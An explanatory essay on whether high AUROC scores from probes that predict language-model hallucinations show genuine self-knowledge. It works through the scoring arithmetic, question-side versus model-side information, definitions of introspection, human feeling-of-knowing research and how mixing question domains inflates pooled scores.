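# Does a high AUROC on hallucination-detection benchmarks show that a language model knows what it does not know?

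## What a hallucination-detection score measures

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When asked a factual question, it nearly always produces an answer, whether or not it learned the fact in training. A wrong answer given as if it were right is called a hallucination. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2023) compares two outputs of the model Falcon-7B. The model correctly completed "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but it completed "Tsar Peter I was born in" with 1984 and added that he graduated from a Croatian university. The second output is as fluent as the first, and a reader who had never heard of Peter I would have little reason to doubt it.

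Hallucination-detection methods try to catch hallucinated answers automatically. The methods that bear on self-knowledge use the long lists of numbers a model computes internally while it processes a question. A small classifier trained on those numbers can often predict whether the answer will be wrong. Researchers usually report the classifier's performance as an AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The better results pass 0.80. How far a high score supports the conclusion that the model in some sense knows what it does not know depends on how researchers obtained the score.

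### From a question to a score

Snyder and colleagues ran a simple experiment. They asked six openly available models questions with short, checkable answers and gave them no documents to consult. They made some of the questions, about capitals, company founders and birthplaces, from T-REx, a collection of facts about pairs of things. The others came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

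Snyder and colleagues marked an answer as right if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the output, and as a hallucination otherwise. They checked 100 of these marks by hand and found 98 correct. They had wrongly marked "the girdle of Hippolyte" as a hallucination because the reference answer was "magical girdle". They had also marked an output as right when the model had only repeated the question, which contained "Earl of Stockton", one of the accepted answers.

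Other researchers mark responses differently, so the same output can count as a hallucination in one study but not in another. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, uses another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark responses and excludes those in which the tested model declined to answer. Under one marking instruction in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a vague wrong answer is incorrect but not a hallucination, unless it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail.

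For each question, the researchers also save data from inside the model. Usually this is a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. In LLaMA-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, each list has 4,096 entries. An alternative that contains much less information is the confidence score, the probability the model gives to the next token. Snyder and colleagues recorded their data after the model had processed the whole question but before it produced any of its answer.

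Then they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the saved numbers as input and learns to output "right" or "wrong" while the language model stays fixed. Their probe was a network with a single hidden layer of 256 units. They trained it on a random 80 per cent of the questions and scored it on the other 20 per cent.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, put the whole procedure in a few symbols. A model θ takes a question x, which yields an internal state s = θ(x). Marking the answer gives k, true or false. The probe φ learns from many pairs (s, k) to produce a forecast

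k̂ = φ(s).

The probe learns from labeled internal states of the model, not from a list of what the model knows, so any feature of a state that correlates with the labels can improve its predictions.

### Before the answer or after it

Hallucination prediction uses only information from before the model answers, while hallucination detection in the narrow sense can also use the answer itself. Papers often call both tasks "detection", which makes their scores look more comparable than they are.

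Seo and colleagues argue that predicting hallucinations is a better setting for studying self-knowledge than detecting them. A detector has the question and the finished answer as well as the model's state, so the task may become reading comprehension. For example, the prompt about Peter I calls for a place, but Falcon's output begins with a year. Anyone could mark that answer as suspect without knowing anything about Falcon or Russia.

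A probe that predicts hallucinations before the model answers cannot use the written answer, but hidden states carry some information about the response to come, as Seo and colleagues note. So the probe could in principle detect what sort of answer is coming. In most of the data of Snyder and colleagues, however, it could not have relied on the first visible token, because 96 per cent of responses opened with the same line break. The hidden states behind those line breaks still differed between right and wrong answers.

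Both settings include the full question. The model computes the state from the question, so the state carries information about the question, such as its topic, along with any information about the model, such as whether this model holds the fact.

### AUROC by hand

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers falsely flagged, as the threshold for raising a flag moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a much plainer meaning. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random: AUROC is the probability that the wrong one has the higher risk score, with a tie counting as half. In symbols, with S⁺ the score of a random wrong answer and S⁻ that of a random right one,

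AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

Six questions are enough to work one out. The marks and scores below are invented.

| Question | Model's answer | Probe's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tsar Peter I born? | wrong | 0.90 |
| Who founded Amazon? | right | 0.60 |
| Which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297? | wrong | 0.40 |
| On which Mediterranean island is Sliema? | right | 0.40 |
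| What is the capital of England? | right | 0.20 |
| What is the capital of Germany? | right | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the four right ones gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The Peter I question, at 0.90, scores higher than all four right answers, which gives 4 points. The Scottish question, at 0.40, scores lower than Amazon (0 points), the same as Sliema (½) and higher than the two capitals (2), which gives 2½. The total is 6½ out of 8, so the AUROC is 0.81, about the level that attracts attention in this field, even though the probe scored one of the model's two errors lower than a question the model got right.

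AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves it at 0.81. If the scores are read as probabilities of error, the original ones add up to 2.6 expected errors, close to the actual 2, but the divided ones add up to 0.26. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which is whether, for example, about 40 in 100 answers with a stated risk of 40 per cent are wrong.

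AUROC also doesn't tell a user which threshold to use for flagging answers. A user who flags every answer scoring above 0.80 catches one error and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.30, the user catches both errors but also flags two of the four correct answers. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a hospital and a quiz app would each choose a different one.

AUROC is still useful because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't reward a classifier for always predicting the more common outcome. Falcon-40B, the largest model that Snyder and colleagues tested, answered 6 per cent of the birthplace questions correctly. A classifier that labelled every answer incorrect would be 94 per cent accurate but useless. Its AUROC would be 0.5, since every pair of correct and incorrect answers would be tied.

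For the question of self-knowledge, the score's most important omission is whether the model itself uses the signal. The probe is a separate program that researchers trained using an answer key. It can score well even if the model doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, just as a blood test can accurately rank patients by their risk of a heart attack without the patients knowing their risk.

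### The early reports

Much of the talk of models "knowing" goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic that examined two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to one of its own answers being correct when shown that answer. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, predicted from the question alone. To train this prediction, the researchers randomly sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. They added an extra output to the model for P(IK) and trained the whole model along with it, so this was not a probe in the strict sense.

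On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864. The same model, trained to forecast only on trivia, scored 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were rather poor. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.194. Lower is better, and always answering "50 per cent" would give 0.25. When the model was also trained on other tasks, including arithmetic, its arithmetic AUROC rose to 0.987 and its Brier score fell to 0.042.

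Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model with calibrated answers to questions about its own knowledge "must know something about what it knows". But they acknowledge in a footnote that the model trained on P(IK) might instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, a probe that became a standard tool. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), SAPLMA is a network with three small hidden layers that takes a language model's activations as input and classifies a statement as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell tried it on OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, training on five topics and testing on a sixth. The statements came from a ready-made dataset rather than from the model's own answers to questions. A good result therefore shows that something in the activations separates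 true statements from false ones, but it does not show that the model can foresee its own mistakes.

Snyder and colleagues tested whether hallucinations can be predicted before they occur. They offered their classifiers as a way to warn users and made no claim about self-awareness. Their highest AUROC was 0.82 (the abstract says "up to 0.80"), for Falcon-40B on all four question sets pooled together. On each set separately, the same method scored between 0.70 and 0.76 for that model. The sets differ greatly in difficulty, with Falcon-40B answering 67 per cent of the trivia questions correctly but only 6 per cent of the birthplace questions, and pooling such different sets can by itself raise an AUROC.

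*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the whole model instead of using a probe. In the training data, the reference answer is followed by "I am sure" if the original model answered the question correctly and "I am unsure" if it did not. At test time, the model answers first and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure. The confidence value combines the probability of that completion with the probability of the answer.

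They measure ranking by average precision rather than AUROC. The answers are listed from most to least confident, the share of answers so far that are right is noted at each right answer, and those shares are averaged. The six questions above, with the tie resolved against the probe, give (1 + 1 + ¾ + ⅘) / 4 = 0.89, where the AUROC was 0.81. Average precision also has a different baseline, because a random order scores roughly the share of answers that are right. On questions from ParaRel, a set of simple facts such as a person's citizenship, Zhang and colleagues report between 93.2 and 94.4 per cent with uncertainty training when the test topics match the training topics. Ordinary fine-tuning scored between 92.9 and 94.0, so hardly any of the high score is due to the uncertainty training.

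Seo and colleagues are not quite right to credit both Snyder and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues with an AUROC above 0.80 in hallucination prediction on the datasets they go on to criticise. Snyder and colleagues did pass 0.80 in prediction, but on T-REx and TriviaQA, which are not among those datasets. Zhang and colleagues did use several of those datasets, including ParaRel, but they measured average precision and had a fine-tuned model judge its own finished answer. This error barely weakens the criticism, because Seo and colleagues trained their own probes and showed that high scores in true prediction do exist. With LLaMA-3-8B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 on ParaRel, 0.81 on HotpotQA (questions that need two or more facts) and 0.77 on Mintaka (a varied set of factual questions).

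High AUROCs are far from universal. Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same rules, mainly with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the question-answering datasets, average AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.82, depending on the detector and model. Across all types of task, the range was 0.50 to 0.93. The detector SAPLMA got the highest score on a test of calling software tools, but it scored between 0.60 and 0.73 on computer code. On question answering, it scored 0.81 with one model and 0.74 with another.

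An AUROC above 0.80 is hard to interpret unless you know the task and the model. These scores also measure detection rather than prediction, because the methods that use internal states averaged those states, by default, over the tokens of the finished answer. The difference between these scores and the prediction results of Snyder and colleagues therefore can't be read simply as progress in the field.

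### From the score to self-awareness

Earlier work, Seo and colleagues complain, has often equated self-awareness with hallucination detection itself. Written out, the step from the one to the other takes four premises:

1. The predictor ranks the model's errors well.
2. The texts of the question and the answer alone could not do as well.
3. The extra information concerns this model in particular.
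4. The model itself has access to that information.

The evidence supports self-awareness, meaning that a model draws on its own state to judge what it knows, only if all four conditions hold. A high AUROC is evidence for only the first, and only for the model and questions tested.

If the second premise fails, the probe is doing something a well-read person could do without ever having used Falcon-40B. That person might guess that the model would get most European capitals right but few birthplaces of minor officials, and could use that guess to rank its answers reasonably well by how likely they are to be wrong.

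The third can fail even where the second holds. Suppose a hidden state contains a good estimate of how rarely a name appears in print, better than anyone could make from the wording of the question. A probe would predict the model's errors better by using it. But most language models make mistakes on rare names, so the estimate would predict another model's errors about as well, and it would be knowledge about names rather than about what the model itself knows.

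Fourth, a probe may find a good signal about the model that has no effect on what the model says. A comparison by Li and colleagues gives some reason not to assume that a model can use the signal a probe finds. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.81, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68. This gap is weak evidence, because the probe learned from labeled examples and the stated confidence did not, and because 0.68 is well above chance. But it does mean that a probe's success can't be counted as the model's own.

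## Knowing about the question and knowing about oneself

Suppose a probe uses Falcon-40B's hidden state to predict that the model will get a minor official's birthplace wrong. The probe may be detecting only that the question asks for a birthplace, a kind of question this model usually gets wrong. Or it may be detecting signs that the model tried and failed to recall information about this particular man. The prediction is the same in both cases, but only the second is relevant to self-knowledge.

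Question-side information is whatever a competent reader can take from the question, such as its subject, form and likely difficulty. Model-side information concerns the particular model that has to answer, especially whether it holds the fact asked for. Two research groups have written this difference as a formula.

### Two ways to split a hidden state

Seo and colleagues write the internal state s as the union of a question part and a model part:

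s = s_Q ∪ s_M.

The question part covers what different models could share, such as the domain of the question or whether it offers a choice of answers. The model part covers what belongs to one model, such as whether it has the knowledge it needs and how confident it is. An ordinary probe φ can draw on both, so its forecast is k̂ = φ(s_Q, s_M). Seo and colleagues reserve the word self-awareness for a forecast from the model part alone:

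k̂ = φ(s_M).

Nobody can run this, because researchers can extract s but can't tell which of its 4,096 numbers belong to which part. Seo and colleagues therefore estimate the model's share by subtracting the score of a question-only predictor.

The formula also leaves out the fourth premise, that the model itself has access to the information. φ is the researchers' probe, so a model could meet this definition of self-awareness without using s_M.

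Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, split the hidden state h in a similar way:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private,

where ⊕ joins two components. The public component holds features of the question that any model processing it could access. The private component holds states specific to one model, such as whether it managed to retrieve a memory. Ashuach and colleagues call the private component "privileged knowledge", and they count only states that help to predict whether the answer will be correct.

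The two splits look alike, but they use different outside models for comparison. Ashuach and colleagues mainly use other language models of about the same size, while Seo and colleagues use a very small text encoder. For example, an estimate of how rarely a name appears in print is public if other large models share it. The small encoder may well lack that estimate. The subtraction would then leave it counted as part of the model's self-awareness, even though it belongs with the question by Seo and colleagues' own definition.

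### What introspection adds

Introspection gives people a kind of access to their own minds that nobody else has. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) give the example of hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to judge from your face or what you tell them.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this into a definition for language models. Introspection, for them, is access to facts about oneself that nobody could derive from the training data alone. A model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if

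1. M1 correctly reports F when asked, and
2. a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

They try it on three statements. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails too, because developers are likely to have put it in the training data or the prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" passes depends on how the model was trained. If trainers gave it a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from that feedback. If they gave it none, the statement could be introspective.

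Unlike the two formulas, this definition requires a report from the model. It excludes certain sources of the report but does not specify how the model must arrive at it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is stricter, requiring that a model's description of its internal state be accurate and causally depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state internally before or while describing it. Lindsey admits that this last condition is hard to demonstrate and does not demonstrate it directly.

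*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a less demanding, "lightweight" conception of introspection that doesn't require immediacy or strong privileged access. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this conception counts too much as introspection. They asked models about their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. As Aoki and colleagues recount, a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature, whatever the true setting was, an inference that another model could make from the same text.

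When a model outputs "I'm not sure" because a question looks hard, its caution may be correct and useful, but the model is judging the question rather than itself. Introspective access requires a model to judge or report on itself using its own internal state, not by inferring from outside evidence.

### Lincoln, the mountains and a bad record in history

Seo and colleagues imagine a model that is weak in history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has learned only that the model does badly on history questions will wrongly predict an error on a question about Lincoln. They argue that a person in the model's position would feel that they knew about him.

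Lincoln is an awkward choice, though, because he is famous. Most language models can answer questions about him, so someone who had never seen this model would guess that it can too. A correct forecast about Lincoln shows that the predictor uses more than the question's domain, but it may still be using only the question and nothing specific to the model. Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns and found that familiarity with the concepts accounted for a substantial part of what probes could predict on factual questions. A better test case would be an obscure schoolmaster whose biography was in one model's training data but not in another's.

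Suppose a model truthfully outputs, "I am usually bad at history." This is model-side information, since another model might be good at history. But it describes a track record, which an outsider could learn by marking a few hundred answers and which the model could know without consulting its present state. It doesn't help decide whether the model knows about Lincoln. A model that picked up the sentence in training would also fail Lindsey's causal requirement, because it could produce the same sentence whatever happened inside it when the Lincoln question arrived.

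Even a predictor that sees only the question can reflect the model's track record, because researchers train it on marks for that model's answers. If the model does badly at history, the predictor will learn this from the marks. Seo and colleagues describe such a predictor as involving no information about the model, which is true of the model's hidden states but not of its track record.

The opposite problem arises with the SelfAware dataset. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset to measure what the paper calls self-knowledge. It contains 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 unanswerable ones, such as whether we are alone in the universe or what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. Three analysts independently judged the unanswerable questions, and Yin and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed.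 A model does well if it expresses uncertainty about the unanswerable questions but not the answerable ones.

The labels are therefore the same for every answerer. Seo and colleagues point out that a question like "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whether the answerer is a small model, a large model or a person, and regardless of how much they know about mountains. Telling such questions from factual ones takes reading comprehension.

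The answerable half makes matters worse. Yin and colleagues assumed that models have the knowledge to answer these questions, because Wikipedia covers them and models train on Wikipedia. Yet GPT-4, the best model they tested, answered only 42.64 per cent of them correctly. Imagine a model with that accuracy and a perfect sense of its own limits. It would express uncertainty about all 1,032 unanswerable questions, and also about the roughly 1,340 answerable ones that it was going to get wrong. SelfAware would count every one of those 1,340 as a mistake. Yin and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions caught with the share of expressions of uncertainty that the labels support. For this ideal model it would be

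F1 = (2 × 1,032) / (2 × 1,032 + 1,340) ≈ 0.61.

GPT-4 scored 0.75 on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 0.85. A model with no factual knowledge could score a perfect 1 if it could recognise every kind of unanswerable question in the dataset, such as philosophical or purely subjective ones.

SelfAware has one advantage over a probe, which is that it scores the model's own words, so any information it measures is information the model can use. But that information is about the question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) still describes the dataset as a benchmark of self-knowledge, and reports only how often a model declines the unanswerable questions. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on that measure.

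### Two copies with half the facts each

A thought experiment can take the question out of the picture entirely. Take two copies of a model and a set of facts, and arrange things so that each copy knows exactly the half that the other lacks. Ask both copies every question and pool the results. A question-only predictor sees the same text whichever copy is answering, so it has to give both the same risk score. With four questions and some invented scores, the pool looks like this:

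| Question | Predictor's risk score | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0.6 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.3 | wrong | right |
| 4 | 0.1 | wrong | right |

The four wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and so do the four right ones. There are 16 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in 6 pairs, lower in 6 and the same in 4. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 2) / 16 = 0.5.

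Any other score that depends only on the question would give the same result. Each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so the wrong answers' scores, S⁺, and the right answers' scores, S⁻, have the same distribution. Therefore P(S⁺ > S⁻) = P(S⁺ < S⁻), and the AUROC, which counts ties as half, is always ½.

The predictor can't do better than chance on the pool, however well it understands the questions and however much it knows about fame or difficulty. This limit doesn't apply to either copy alone, where the scores in the table have an AUROC of 0 on copy A and 1 on copy B.

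A probe that reads the hidden states could score above 0.5, but what that would show depends on how the facts were divided. Suppose copy A got all the science and copy B all the history. Their hidden states may well differ in ways that reveal which copy produced them. A probe that identified the copy and the subject could then score a perfect 1 without detecting whether the copy held a particular fact. It would again be using a track record, in this case that A is bad at history.

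Assigning each fact to one of the copies by coin toss removes this route. Neither copy then has a strong subject, and on questions absent from the probe's training, the probe can beat chance only by detecting something about whether the copy has learned the fact. That would be good evidence of model-side information, but the probe would be what uses it. Introspective access would require the copies themselves to say "I don't know" about the facts they lack, based on their own states.

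Kadavath and colleagues came fairly close to this arrangement with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same architecture. They trained one on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of poorer web text. They then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK), its forecast that it would know the answer, was higher on the questions that it alone got right (for one model, 0.463 compared with 0.408 on the other's questions). The difference is in the right direction, but it is small, and the training texts were not assigned at random. They may have made the models good at different subjects, and forecasts based only on each model's track record in a subject could then produce the same difference.

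### People predicting their own memory

Psychologists had already encountered this problem in people. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) asked 168 undergraduates general-knowledge questions, such as the name of Chile's capital, in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*. Each student then ranked the questions they had failed to answer by "feeling of knowing", meaning how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer. In a later test on those questions, some students chose from four or eight options, while others relearned the answers or tried to identify them from brief flashes on a screen.

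Nelson and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the results: the student's own ranking, the average feeling of knowing among other people who had failed to recall the same answer, and base-rate difficulty. Base-rate difficulty is the share of people in an earlier study who had recalled the answer.

They measured accuracy with a correlation called gamma, G, which can be converted into the probability V that a predictor puts two questions in the right order: V = ½G + ½. V is close to AUROC, except that gamma ignores ties.

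| Predictor | Mean gamma | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate difficulty | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Other people's feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 0.56 |

So on the two multiple-choice tests, a stranger with a table of other people's results could clearly predict a student's memory better than the student could. On the other two tests, this advantage was absent or uncertain. Nelson and colleagues remark that the advantage helps to explain "mind reading", since a medium can use base rates without access to the client's mind.

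The students did have some knowledge of their own, however. When Nelson and colleagues looked only at pairs of questions of similar difficulty, in the multiple-choice groups, the student's feeling of knowing had a gamma of 0.34, while base-rate difficulty had a gamma of 0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero. These convert to 0.67 and 0.54. The students' private information showed an advantage only when difficulty was held roughly constant, much as the two copies hold the question constant.

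It is less clear what that information was. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a student who remembers having taken a geography course and therefore expects to recognise the capital of Delaware. Other people may not know about the course, but the student can remember it without inspecting their memory for Delaware. Nelson and colleagues still count this as "privileged access", because they use the term for anything that others happen not to know. They do distinguish knowledge of particular items from knowing that one's memory is generally poor. Knowing that one's memory is generally poor lowers every forecast alike and so doesn't affect their ranking, whereas knowing that one is weak in geography changes the ranking if the test includes other subjects.

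Human self-knowledge is therefore a more modest standard than the literature on language models sometimes assumes. Seo and colleagues write that humans can recognise when they lack knowledge and refrain from answering, whereas language models lack such awareness, and they cite Koriat's work on the feeling of knowing. But Koriat (1993) describes the standard finding as prediction "above chance, though far from perfect". A middling score does not rule out self-knowledge in a student, so it would not rule it out in a model either.

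### Can the two kinds of information be separated?

A serious objection to this distinction is that a model computes its entire hidden state from the question, using weights it acquired in training, so every number in the state depends on both. The formulas nevertheless treat the state as if it had two parts. Difficulty is hard to attribute to the question alone because, as Seo and colleagues note, complexity is relative, and a model that knows a field well may answer a complex question correctly. Familiarity with a name is equally hard to classify, because it reflects both how famous the person is and which texts the model was trained on.

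The objection is stronger for a single model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the text of the question determines both the model's state and the mark its answer receives. A question-only predictor with unlimited examples and computing power could in principle learn the whole pattern, leaving no additional model-side information.

Information about the question and information about the model can also be useful only in combination. In the example of the copies that divided the facts by subject, knowing the subject of a question gives an AUROC of 0.5 in the pool, and so does knowing which copy is answering, but knowing both predicts every error. Seo and colleagues assume that the score from both kinds of information is roughly the sum of what each contributes. Here, subtracting the question's contribution from the combined score would credit the entire improvement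 to information about the model, even though knowing which copy is answering doesn't help predict errors without knowing the subject.

The best reply is to compare predictors instead of sorting the contents of the state. Suppose we keep the question fixed and change the model, as with the two copies. If the forecasts change and stay accurate, they depend on something about the model, wherever in the state it may be. For a single model, we can compare its forecasts with those of an outsider who has limited examples and computing power. Song and colleagues explicitly require introspection to be more reliable than a process that is available to a third party and uses the same amount of computation or less. An imaginary predictor with unlimited examples and computing power is then not a relevant rival.

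This preserves the distinction, but what counts as "model-side" now depends on which outsider the model is compared with. For Aoki and colleagues, the outsider sees only the model's input and output texts, while for Binder and colleagues it is a stronger model with access to the training data. An estimate of how rarely a name appears in print could count as privileged if the outsider has only the text, but not if the outsider is another language model. Outperforming a weak outsider is therefore little evidence that a model knows about itself. Matching a strong outsider doesn't rule out self-knowledge either, because models often succeed and fail on the same questions, as Ashuach and colleagues point out. Another model's failure to find an answer in its own memory can therefore serve as a proxy for the same failure in the model under test.

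## How the mix of questions can produce a high AUROC

Test sets for hallucination prediction usually combine subjects that a model mostly gets right with subjects that it mostly gets wrong. A predictor can then reach a high AUROC by identifying the subject, even if it can't predict which questions within a subject the model will get right.

### The arithmetic for two domains

Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and 100 history questions. It gets 80 of the geography questions right but only 20 of the history questions. The predictor uses only the subject, so it gives every question in a subject the same risk score.

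| Subject | Risk score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
| History | 0.8 | 20 | 80 |

Pairing the 100 wrong answers with the 100 right ones gives 10,000 pairs. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, the wrong answer is about history and the right one is about geography, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, the subjects are reversed, so it ranks them incorrectly. The other 3,200 pairs are ties because both answers are about the same subject, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. The AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80.

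The same steps work for any two domains of equal size with accuracies p and 1 − p, where p is at least one half. A share p of the wrong answers comes from the harder domain, and a share p of the right answers comes from the easier one. Therefore

P(S⁺ > S⁻) = p²

P(S⁺ = S⁻) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

AUROC = p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p.

So the AUROC equals the model's accuracy in its better domain. Within each domain, the predictor does no better than chance. It gives a question about Abraham Lincoln the same score as one about an obscure schoolmaster, because both are history.

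### Any number of domains

For more domains, number them from the lowest error rate to the highest. Let a_g be the share of all wrong answers that fall in domain g, and b_g the share of all right answers. A predictor that scores each domain by its error rate has

AUROC = Σ_g a_g (½ b_g + Σ_{h<g} b_h).

The AUROC counts each pair of a wrong and a right answer as 1 if the right answer comes from an easier domain and as 1/2 if both come from the same domain. If domain g supplies a share w_g of the questions and has error rate e_g, and the overall error rate is ē, then the domain's share of the wrong answers is a_g = w_g e_g / ē and its share of the right answers is b_g = w_g (1 − e_g) / (1 − ē). No other score based only on the domain can give a higher AUROC.

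Falcon-40B answered 67 per cent of the trivia questions from Snyder and colleagues correctly, but only 6 per cent of the birthplace questions. In an equal mixture of the two sets, using only the name of the set to predict whether an answer was correct would give an AUROC of 0.83. Snyder and colleagues pooled four sets, so this is not an estimate for their data, but it helps to explain why Falcon's pooled score was higher than its score on any separate set.

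*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tests six hallucination detectors on three datasets, each from a different domain. Four small open models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from each dataset, giving 200 responses per dataset. The error rates on the three datasets were 2.5, 74 and 93 per cent.

| Dataset | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science) | 195 | 5 |
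| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 52 | 148 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 14 | 186 |

Each wrong answer on TruthfulQA gets full credit against 195 + 52 right answers and half credit against 14, or 254 points. Each wrong answer on Natural Questions gets 195 + 26 = 221 points, and each on ARC-Challenge gets 97.5. The sum is

186 × 254 + 148 × 221 + 5 × 97.5 = 80,439.5

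out of 339 × 261 = 88,479 pairs, an AUROC of 0.91. The best of the six detectors, in which the model rates the claims in its own answer, scored 0.688 on the same 600 responses. A program that read only the dataset's name would have beaten it easily. This calculation takes the error rates from the test responses themselves, but they are so far apart that a modest training sample would almost certainly put the datasets in the same order.

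Cherif points out that the error rates differ 37-fold and that they affect the results. But the benchmark's baselines are random scoring, flagging everything, and always predicting the more common class. None of them uses the domain, so they can't show how well the domain alone predicts errors.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) does include such a baseline, for a related task. It estimates how hard each task in several benchmarks is and tests how well the estimates predict which models solve which tasks. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUROC of 0.806, although these estimates cannot rank any two tasks from the same benchmark.

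### Robustness to class imbalance

Researchers often choose AUROC because it works well with unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), for example, cites its "robustness against class imbalance". This property doesn't prevent the mix of questions from affecting the score.

AUROC depends on how the scores are distributed among the right answers and among the wrong answers, not on how many there are of each. If we randomly discarded nine in ten of the right answers in the first example, an average of 8 right answers about geography and 2 about history would remain. The model's overall accuracy would fall from 50 to about 9 per cent, but the AUROC would still be 0.80.

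That robustness concerns the overall error rate. The domain effect comes from differences between the domains' error rates, as these invented cases with two equal-sized domains show:

| Right in domain A | Right in domain B | Right overall | AUROC from the domain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 81% | 90% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.95 |

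In the third row, the model does well in both domains, but the domain alone still gives an AUROC of 0.75 because 19 of every 20 errors fall in domain B. The last row has the highest AUROC even though right and wrong answers are equally common. Checking that a dataset has about as many right answers as wrong ones therefore does not rule out this problem.

### Comparing answers within a domain

The obvious remedy is to compare wrong answers only with right answers from the same domain. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled score as a mixture:

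AUROC_pooled = λ AUROC_within + (1 − λ) AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the geography and history example, λ is 0.32. The within-group AUROC is 0.5 and the between-group AUROC is 6,400 / 6,800 = 0.94, which together give 0.80 again. Any predictor that gives a whole group one score has a within-group AUROC of exactly 0.5.

In that paper, the groups are single problems, each attempted several times. This is the strictest comparison available, because the question stays the same. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) made this comparison for measures of how certain a model is while it reasons. One of them, the logit gap, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for pairs of attempts at the same question. The pooled figure hardly reflects the same-question figure, because on average 99 per cent of the pooled pairs came from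 different questions.

Most hallucination benchmarks record one answer per question, so they contain no same-question pairs at all. Researchers can still group the questions by domain.

Biostatisticians developed this kind of correction for medical tests. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) uses the example of PSA, a blood protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. Men with the disease tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have more PSA even without the disease. Some of PSA's apparent predictive power on a pooled curve therefore comes from age. Age is the covariate, a background variable that could distort the comparison, as the domain does for a hallucination predictor.

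The covariate-adjusted ROC curve uses a separate threshold for each age, so that the same share of healthy men is falsely flagged at every age. It plots the share of cancers caught against that share. In a large study of physicians, age-specific PSA thresholds that falsely flagged 5 per cent of healthy men caught 27 per cent of the men who later developed prostate cancer.

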